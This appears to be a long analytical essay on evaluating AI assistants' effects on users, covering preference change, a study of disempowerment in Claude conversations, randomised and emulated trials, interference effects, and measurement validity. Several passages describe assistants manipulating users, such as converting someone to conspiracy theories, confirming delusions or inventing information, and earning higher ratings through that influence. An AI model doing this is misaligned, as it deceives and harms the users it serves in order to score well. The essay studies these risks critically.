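The initial standard can also reward changing someone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being one. The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

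Limiting how far ahead an assistant plans is only a partial remedy. Carroll and colleagues studied simple models in which one action permanently changes the person's preferences. They proved that, under the current standard, if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change. A shorter plan may end before the change becomes worthwhile, but it can also leave out the later downsides of influence, such as the loss of a reader's trust after clickbait gets a click.

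### Two selves, two rankings

Suppose a user rates the life she would have with version A at 6 and with version B at 4. A would leave her preferences unchanged, so she would still rate her life at 6 later. B would change her preferences, and she would later rate her life at 9.

By her initial preferences, A wins by 6 to 4. If each version's own later self does the scoring, B wins by 9 to 6. A randomised trial with a survey at the end would produce the second comparison. We can split B's lead of 3 into two parts:

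$$9 - 6 = (4 - 6) + (9 - 4) = -2 + 5$$

The −2 is the difference in score between two lives judged by the same standard. B scores higher overall only because of the 5, which is the difference in score when one life is judged by two standards. She may have discovered merits in that life that she could not see before, or she may have lowered her standards. She may even want exactly what she wanted before but give higher numbers.

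The score under the current standard depends on when she changes. If her life with B scores 4 for a fraction $f$ of the time and 9 afterwards, it averages $4f + 9(1-f)$, which is above 6 whenever $f$ is less than 0.6. A company could therefore reverse the ranking by making B change people sooner, without improving anything by their original standard.

Asking B's later self to score the other lives too would give a fairer comparison. The table adds invented answers.

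| Who judges | No assistant | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Later self under B | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Both selves prefer either version to none, but they disagree about which is better. If the later self had scored A at 10, both would prefer A, and B's 9 would just reflect more generous scoring.

This is ranking by agreement, applied to a person's possible selves instead of the rewards that fit the data. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as having the assistant do nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, they choose one for which no other is better for some selves without being worse for others. In the table, both A and B would qualify.

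The rule avoids harming any self, but it can be too cautious to be useful. For Bob, the only policy it permits is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including this one, and found that each either rewards questionable influence in some cases or forbids too much. Applying the rule also requires knowing what people would want without the assistant, which may be hard to establish if they use it every day.

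### Acquiring a taste or being manipulated

Some changes in what people want are welcome. A reader who likes only thrillers may ask an assistant for something new, struggle through a difficult novel and come to love difficult novels. An evaluator who used only the reader's initial preferences would count the time spent on that first difficult novel as wasted.

The scores alone can't distinguish such cases from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can push her to exercise. She doesn't want this while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad the trainer pushed her and wants it to do so whenever she is tired. Her example has the same states, actions, rewards and probabilities as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these quantities must treat the two alike. Yet many people would approve of pushing Diana and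 disapprove of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant.

The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) suggests looking at how a preference arose. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. People stop wanting what they cannot have, without meaning to. An assistant could cause this by wrongly telling the accountant that no school would hire her. If she then loses interest in teaching, she will be content with her job and may rate the assistant highly.

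Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available, while preferences that people form by trying both options are more likely to last. An evaluator could therefore tell the accountant about a suitable teaching post and see whether her interest returns. This would help detect wants that an assistant had suppressed. It would not help with wants that the assistant had created, such as Bob's taste for conspiracy theories, because they don't depend on thinking that nothing else is available.

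L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty for trusting the initial self instead. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Paul also imagines people being offered the chance to become vampires, when everyone who has accepted says they love it. Their enthusiasm is a poor guide for a human, because becoming a vampire may be what made them like it, but a human can't know what it is like either. In the two-selves case, the 4 that the initial self gives life with B may likewise be a guess about something she cannot yet imagine.

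Three tests might separate good changes from bad ones. The first is *endorsement after reflection*, meaning that the user is glad of the change after learning how the assistant caused it. A change that depended on a trick she now resents would fail. But she makes this judgment after she has changed, so a bad change can pass, as it does when Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of his conversion.

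*Consent in advance* gives the decision to the initial self. It works well when people can describe the change they want, such as learning to enjoy harder books, but fails when they can't foresee what they are agreeing to, as in Paul's examples. The would-be poet would have consented to his own misery. Consent may also expire. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

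*Restrictions on the process* rule out certain ways of changing people, whatever the result. An assistant might have to avoid false claims, state its aims, present alternatives and stop when asked. Evaluators can check much of this from transcripts without knowing what the user wants. But an assistant can mislead people by carefully selecting true facts, and people may later regret a change that came about through honest argument.

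| Change | Would the user endorse it afterwards? | Would she or he have agreed beforehand? | Was the process acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader comes to love difficult novels | Yes | Yes, if she asked for something new | Yes |
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | Yes | No | No, if the theories are false |
| Diana starts to exercise | Yes | Not while tired | Depends on how hard the trainer pushes |
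| A man becomes a poet and hates it | No | Yes | Yes, if the assistant was honest |

Only the reader clearly passes all three tests. Diana's case shows a drawback of requiring all three, because insisting on her consent at the time would rule out a change she is glad of. The restrictions on process seem the best minimum, since they do not require anyone to decide which self is right. However, they can only exclude bad assistants. If versions A and B both passed, the evaluator would still have to choose between 6 to 4 and 9 to 6.

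Even a change that passes every test may not count as a benefit. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. On this view, an assistant would get no credit for making people crave its company and then supplying it, but it would also get none for the pleasure someone takes in a newly acquired taste for difficult novels.

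### Signs of influence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values.

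A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make such harm more likely. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers both moderate and severe cases.

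| Type of potential | Severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Conversations with signs that harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

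Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Users mostly invited the influence by asking whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgements against their values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. An instant rating would therefore miss much of this harm. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies.

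Users' higher approval of disempowering replies does not necessarily lead training to produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

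The study found changed beliefs and regretted actions, but it did not show that anyone's values had changed. Some users sent messages Claude had written and later said things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they had acted against values they still held. The method would probably miss a real change of values, because it relied on signs such as regret, and someone who has fully adopted new values has no reason to regret acting on them. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track how a person's values changed over several months.

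### Five days with a personalised adviser

In the September 2026 trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

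Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. They also became more willing to act on its advice. After the study, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things.

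Personalisation did not significantly affect closeness, and after the first session both personalised groups were less willing than the others to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember during that session, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the gap. That chatbot did lead people to reveal more over time. Their personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 1.0 from the first session to the fifth, compared with 0.6 in the group without personalisation.

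Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the memory and no-personalisation groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the questionnaire group did not. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of any shared change was due to AI. Discussing relationships every day, or answering the same survey questions repeatedly, may have had similar effects.

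Before the study, the researchers measured participants' values by asking them to rate the importance of principles such as security, tradition and independence. They did not repeat these questions afterwards, so the trial can't show whether those values changed.

| Finding | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Some Claude users adopted conspiracy theories | Changed beliefs |
| Some Claude users sent messages they regretted | Actions that did not fit their values |
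| Participants felt closer to the chatbot | Changed feelings |
| Participants revealed more about themselves | Changed habits |
| Participants were more willing to follow the chatbot's advice | Changed intentions |
| Participants found friendship with chatbots more acceptable | Changed opinions about AI |

The last finding comes closest to a change in values, because it concerns what people consider acceptable. But Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, and neither study found a change in those principles.

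Changes in users' feelings can still distort an evaluation. In the trial, participants rated the chatbot about 0.14 points more useful each session on a five-point scale, although their ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed the same. Suppose a company compares fifth-session ratings of version A with first-session ratings of version B. If usefulness ratings rise at the same rate as in the trial, A will lead by 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 points even if the two versions are equally useful.

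## Experiments that compare people with and without an assistant

Every group in the trial of personalised advisers used a chatbot. To find out what difference an assistant makes, researchers need to compare people who have one with people who don't. But the friends, colleagues and competitors of people without an assistant may have one, which can change the result.

### Three comparisons

Let $Y(a,p)$ be the outcome for a person who uses $a$ while a share $p$ of other people use assistants. The value of $a$ can be version A, version B, 1 for an assistant of any kind, or 0 for none. An evaluator might want to estimate any of three averages.

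| Question | Estimand | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Is version B better for users than version A? | $\mathbb{E}[Y(B,p)-Y(A,p)]$ | Randomly assign users to versions |
| Is one person better off with an assistant, if everyone else carries on as before? | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,p)-Y(0,p)]$ | Randomly give individuals an assistant, or take it away |
| Is a society better off if everyone has an assistant than if nobody does? | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)]$ | Randomly assign whole communities that have little contact with each other |

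A company choosing which version of an assistant to release needs to know how the versions compare. An accountant deciding whether to consult an AI career adviser needs to know how using one affects an individual, while a government considering restrictions needs to know the effects of widespread use. Felton (2026) distinguishes individual from widespread effects for social media in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. Most published trials ask individuals to quit for a few weeks while their friends keep using it. Felton argues that small effects in such trials are therefore little evidence against the view that mass adoption harmed teenagers.

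### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of personal advice run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and was then randomly assigned to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

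In eight of the nine conditions, participants discussed a personal problem with the chatbot. These eight covered every combination of whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for specific actions, and whether the chatbot received the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

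About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later. In the advice conditions, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. Of the control group, 59.5% followed its advice about hobbies. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the second survey, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly raised later well-being compared with the other advice conditions, but not above the control group's.

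People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because people who followed advice about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The control group separates the effect of discussing a problem with GPT-4o from the lift in mood that any friendly chat with it might bring. But it can't show whether people are better off with AI than without it, because everyone used GPT-4o. If both kinds of conversation had raised well-being by 0.3, or both had lowered it by 0.3, the difference between them would still be zero. Scores in all conditions returned roughly to where they had started, so a large lasting effect seems unlikely, but only a group with no chatbot could show how scores would have changed without one. The trial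 therefore compares two policies of one assistant, as an A/B test does. The paper's full title includes the claim that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which is broader than this comparison supports.

The trial also tested only one conversation, and a few weeks is a short time in which to judge a career decision. The accountant could have resigned by the second survey, but she would not yet have taught a class. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply.

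### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

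Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
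| Daily working time | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Emotional state | Not significant |
| Overall psychological well-being | Not significant |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 |

Participants' comments suggest one explanation. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an assistant. An assistant might therefore make people lonelier by answering practical questions well, even if they never use it for friendship. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

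The results are not very precise. The p-value for loneliness during the trial, 0.028, implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be tiny. The findings of no significant effect are also uncertain. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.08, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22, so the true improvement could be as large as the one in loneliness.

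The participants were also paid volunteers who had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it heavily probably didn't join, just as some programmers declined when METR asked them to work without AI. Leaving out these people would change the average a lot, because in surveys a minority of users account for most of the estimated value of chatbots.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. After two weeks without AI, people may report feeling less lonely because they expect to feel better or want the effort to have been worthwhile. Asking the control group to abstain for a day reduces this problem but does not remove it. The follow-up gives some reason to be cautious about self-reports. The fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, but there was no significant difference in use among the 326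 people who shared their ChatGPT records. The records are noisy and cover only one assistant, so the reports may still be right. Reported loneliness cannot be checked against similar records because none exist.

Uneven dropout is another concern. The final survey reached 85.9% of the fourteen-day group but only 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group had an $80 bonus to collect and the control group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the control group differed in loneliness from those who stayed, their absence could bias the comparison. To create a gap of 0.10 at the final survey, they would have to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. That seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the kinds of people who left. The larger effect on loneliness at the follow-up is less certain, because only 76% of the fourteen-day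 group and 66% of the control group remained by then.

Nearly a fifth of the participants who finished in the fourteen-day group used AI when they were supposed to abstain. If they would have benefited from abstaining, the estimate understates the effect of actually giving up AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised AI use among the threats to such trials, along with model updates during a trial.

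### Losing an assistant and never having had one

An abstention trial compares people who have just lost an assistant with people who still have one. Neither group shows what users would be like if they had never had one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the language app Duolingo. Long-time users who stopped for a week would remain about as fluent as before, but that would not mean years of lessons had taught them nothing.

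The error can go in either direction. The table gives invented scores for how well two people can do something that matters to them.

| Person | Never had an assistant | Has one now | Two weeks after losing it | True gain | Gain according to an abstention trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a language with it | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Forgot how to write letters without it | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

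The letter writer does worse without the assistant because it weakened their skill, and the trial counts that difference as a benefit of having the assistant. Short trials may also pick up temporary withdrawal effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could suggest that smoking keeps people calm and slim.

Loneliness may take longer than two weeks to reverse. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for help for three years and lost touch with the friends she used to ask may not regain those friendships after two weeks without it. In the abstention trial, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. This is consistent with effects that build up over time, but long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

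Giving an assistant to people who have never used one would avoid this problem, but those people are an increasingly unusual group, and their experience in the first few weeks may not resemble anyone's after three years.

### When other people's use matters

*Interference* occurs when one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. Suppose job applicants each score 10 if nobody uses an assistant. If everyone uses one, employers receive far more applications and read each less carefully, so applicants score 9. If all but one applicant use an assistant, the one without it competes against polished letters and scores 7.

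In that society, a trial that takes the assistant away from a few individuals finds that having one is worth 9 − 7 = 2. But the arrival of assistants lowered everyone's score from 10 to 9. The two results fit together as follows:

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{-1} = \underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{+2} + \underbrace{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}_{-3}$$

The −3 is the harm that other people's assistants do to someone without one. The trial doesn't measure this harm because both of its groups live in a society where assistants are widespread. The 2 is still the right number for an applicant deciding whether to use an assistant. Similarly, it made sense for students to stay on TikTok even though many would have paid for everyone to quit.

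Interference can also mislead an A/B test. Suppose half of the applicants write their letters with version A and half with version B. If 12% of B's users and 8% of A's get interviews, B looks much better. But if the number of interviews is fixed, B's users gained interviews at the expense of A's, and 10% of applicants would get interviews whether everyone used A or everyone used B.

People can also benefit when others use an assistant, and this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which users could share that they had voted and see how many others had. It led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through its effect on users' friends.

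Felton describes several ways social media could affect people who don't use it. Friends show them posts, pass on their moods or stop meeting in person, and institutions such as newspapers adapt to what spreads online. Assistants could have similar effects. Someone who has ChatGPT may stop asking colleagues for help, so those colleagues have fewer conversations whether or not they use it themselves. In the abstention trial, a relative who was asked for a recipe may have enjoyed the company too, but the trial did not measure relatives' loneliness. If everyone gave up AI, people would both ask and be asked more often, so loneliness might fall by more than 0.10.

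A vaccine can also protect people who don't receive it, so vaccine researchers have a design for separating these effects. In a *two-stage randomised trial*, they randomly assign whole communities to different levels of vaccination, then randomly choose who in each community gets the vaccine. Suppose a similar trial gives assistants to 80% of people in some towns and to nobody in others, and the scores are the same as in the job example.

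| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in towns with assistants | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Indirect | Non-users in towns with assistants and people in towns without | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Total | Users in towns with assistants and people in towns without | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Overall | Everyone in towns with assistants and everyone in towns without | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 − 10 = −1.4 |

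A trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, used this design. It randomly assigned villages different shares of households to treat, then chose the households at random. Such trials assume *partial interference*, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* defines as interference within groups but not between them. The assumption may be roughly true for health habits in villages, but it would be false for job applicants if people from different towns compete for the same jobs.

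The polling organisation SMRC and Princeton University ran a trial with 1,502 adults in Indonesian cities to compare quitting social media alone with quitting together (SMRC, *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, 2026). For a month, 399 were asked to quit alone, 701 to quit along with any willing adults in their household, and 402 to carry on as usual. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) reports that mental health improved in both quitting groups compared with the control group. Felton regards the trial as suggestive evidence that quitting together has a larger effect per person, but notes that only about a third of the other household members complied. A household is also a small part of most people's social lives. A trial would need to include a large part of a country to capture how employers or newspapers adapt.

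### Designs for when nearly everyone has an assistant

Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find a representative group of people who don't use social media. The same may soon be true of assistants. Researchers can still learn from differences in when, where or how much people use them, but each such comparison depends on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

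| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered access | Places that get an assistant early and places that get it late | Both would have changed by the same amount without it |
| Randomised encouragement | People who receive an offer to use it and people who don't | The offer affects outcomes only by changing who uses it |
| Outage | The same people before, during and after | Nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time |
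| Ban | Places with a ban and places without | Both would have changed by the same amount without the ban |
| Cluster trial | Randomly chosen groups with and without it | One group's use does not affect another group |
| Emulated trial | Survey respondents who use it often and those who don't | Similar respondents differ in their use only by chance |

With *staggered access*, researchers compare changes instead of levels. Suppose average loneliness rises from 4.0 to 4.5 at colleges that get an assistant this year, and from 4.2 to 4.4 at colleges that will get it next year. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to study its effect on mental health. If a company launches first at colleges where students are already becoming lonelier, the estimated effect will include that trend. Choosing the order at random would solve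 this problem, but the comparison would still end when the last colleges get access.

*Randomised encouragement* leaves everyone free to use the assistant. Suppose researchers offer a random half of participants a free subscription. Of these people, 60% use the assistant regularly, compared with 40% of the others, and their average well-being is 0.1 points higher. If the offer affects well-being only through use and puts nobody off, the whole difference must come from the 20% it persuaded. The effect on them is therefore

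$$\frac{0.1}{0.60-0.40} = 0.5$$

This figure does not apply to people who would have used the assistant anyway, who may be the ones who benefit most.

The calculation can also go wrong when people interact. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) randomly assigned groups of negotiators to different kinds of AI help, but 28% to 38% of those with access never used it to make a proposal. One of the paper's estimates divides the effect of access by the share who used it. This attributes the whole effect to the users, although a negotiator who ignores the AI may still gain or lose when others in the group use it. The paper also reports the effect of access on whole groups, which avoids this problem.

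An *outage* takes an assistant away from all its users at once, so researchers don't have to recruit volunteers or pay people to stop using it. But it comes without warning and may last only a few hours, so it is better for measuring disruption than life without assistants. If heavy demand during exams causes the outage, students' stress may come more from the exams than from losing the assistant.

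A ban can last longer and apply to a whole community, so it comes closer to showing how a society would fare without assistants. But a school may introduce a ban because its results are already getting worse, or bring in other rules at the same time. Felton points out that a school's smartphone ban doesn't stop students from using social media at home, and that methods for studying bans are more credible for short-term effects than for long-term ones. Like an abstention trial, a ban also has the problem of removing something people have already used.

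### A trial emulated from surveys

In a *target trial emulation*, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it as closely as they can with existing data. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using surveys of American adults from between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 people in the first survey, 2,862 used generative AI at least several times a week. They compared frequent users with people who used it less or not at all, and weighted the data to make the groups more alike.

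The study measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The change in score was 0.18 points lower for frequent users than for the other group, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The study found no sign that frequent use made people more depressed, and the interval rules out a large average effect if the assumptions hold.

An earlier survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. It measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it could not show which came first. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the same point about isolation, which could be a cause of using an assistant, a result of it, or both. Perlis and colleagues, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use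 and Depression*, suggest that confounding may explain such earlier findings.

Another possible explanation is that AI had already made some frequent users depressed before the first survey, since many of them had probably started using it by then. Their scores would have been high from the start and might not have risen any further. This harm would appear in a survey that compared levels of depression, but not in a comparison of later changes.

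The emulation also requires that, among people with the same recorded traits, frequent use is unrelated to anything else that affects later depression. Each kind of person must have had some chance of being in either group, much as off-policy evaluation requires overlap. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to return, and this was especially true of frequent users, the study would understate the harm.

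Emulations of medical trials have matched the real trials fairly well. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulated results with those of the real trials and found a correlation of 0.58. Among the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design more closely, the correlation was 0.83. But 93% of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioural interventions because they are hard to standardise and measure. Chatbot use is more like a behavioural intervention than a drug, because two people who use a chatbot every day may do very different things with it.

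Even a perfect emulation of this kind would show only whether an individual is better off using AI less often. All respondents lived in a country where other people were already using it, so the surveys cannot show how they would have fared if nobody had used AI.

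## Combining imperfect measures

Every experiment needs an outcome to compare, but ratings, usage and later regret can all mislead. A company could collect several of these measures and hope that their faults cancel out. Psychologists have a similar problem, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly.

### Testing a measure without a correct answer

A *construct* is an attribute, such as anxiety, that we suppose people have and that affects how they do on a test. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the test measures it. Medical researchers can compare a surrogate with survival across many trials, but psychologists have no perfect measure of anxiety to compare a test with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking a set of predictions instead. Their *nomological network* is a system of laws that connects the construct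 with other constructs and things researchers can observe.

In their example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with how tense fellow students think the test-takers are, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the test-takers' thinking. The scores have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

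A new measure can become more trustworthy than the one researchers first used to check it. People once judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, and now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. User ratings could likewise be a starting point for better measures of an assistant's value, although no theory of good advice comes close to the physics of heat.

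For a score that is supposed to measure the quality of career advice, a small network might contain these predictions:

| Prediction | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Experienced careers counsellors score higher than people with no training | The score misses expertise |
| Users randomly assigned to a higher-scoring adviser regret their decisions less a year later | The score measures how the conversation felt |
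| Rewriting the same advice in a more confident tone leaves the score unchanged | The score rewards tone |

Cronbach and Meehl warned that people can validate a measure together only if they accept roughly the same network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks, and another includes repressed hostility. If a test detects repressed hostility, the first will count that against the test and the second will count it in the test's favour. Similarly, someone who judges advice by what the accountant wants today and someone who judges it by her considered wishes would expect different results from a good score. Construct validity therefore can't settle which standard to use.

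Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that every score reflects the measurement method as well as the trait. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Different methods should agree about the same trait, which they called *convergent validity*. Measures of different traits should not agree too closely, which they called *discriminant validity*.

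One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both from classmates' ratings | 0.74 |
| Courtesy from ratings and courtesy from the test | 0.13 |
| Honesty from ratings and honesty from the test | 0.12 |

The children's ratings of two different traits agreed with each other far more closely than the two methods agreed on either trait. The children may partly have been rating how much they liked each other, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. A company would see the same pattern if users' scores for an assistant's accuracy correlated strongly with their scores for its friendliness but only weakly with fact-checkers' scores for its accuracy.

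Researchers now apply these ideas to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as social bias, often ranked the models very differently. A shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used AI judges were especially likely to agree with each other.

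One bias benchmark includes a question about who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss this because it reasons badly, not because it is biased. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more strongly with accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove one is bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several separate things.

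*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should write down the nomological network before they build the benchmark. Before a trial, a company that evaluates an assistant could likewise write down which results would count against each of its measures.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three measures all favour version B of an assistant, and each has a 20% chance of favouring the worse version. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. Their agreement turns even odds into odds of 64 to 1 that B is better. If the three always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as with a single measure.

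Averaging has the same limit. If $n$ measures each have an error variance of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the error variance of their average is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

For ten measures with a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. Even a million such measures would leave a variance of 0.8. But adding one measure with independent errors and a variance of 1 to the original ten would reduce the variance to 0.45, if the company weighted the new measure and the average of the ten by their precision. A new measure with a variance of 2 would still reduce it to 0.58, so adding one noisy measure with independent errors can reduce the variance more than adding any number of similar measures.

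AI judges' errors can be strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

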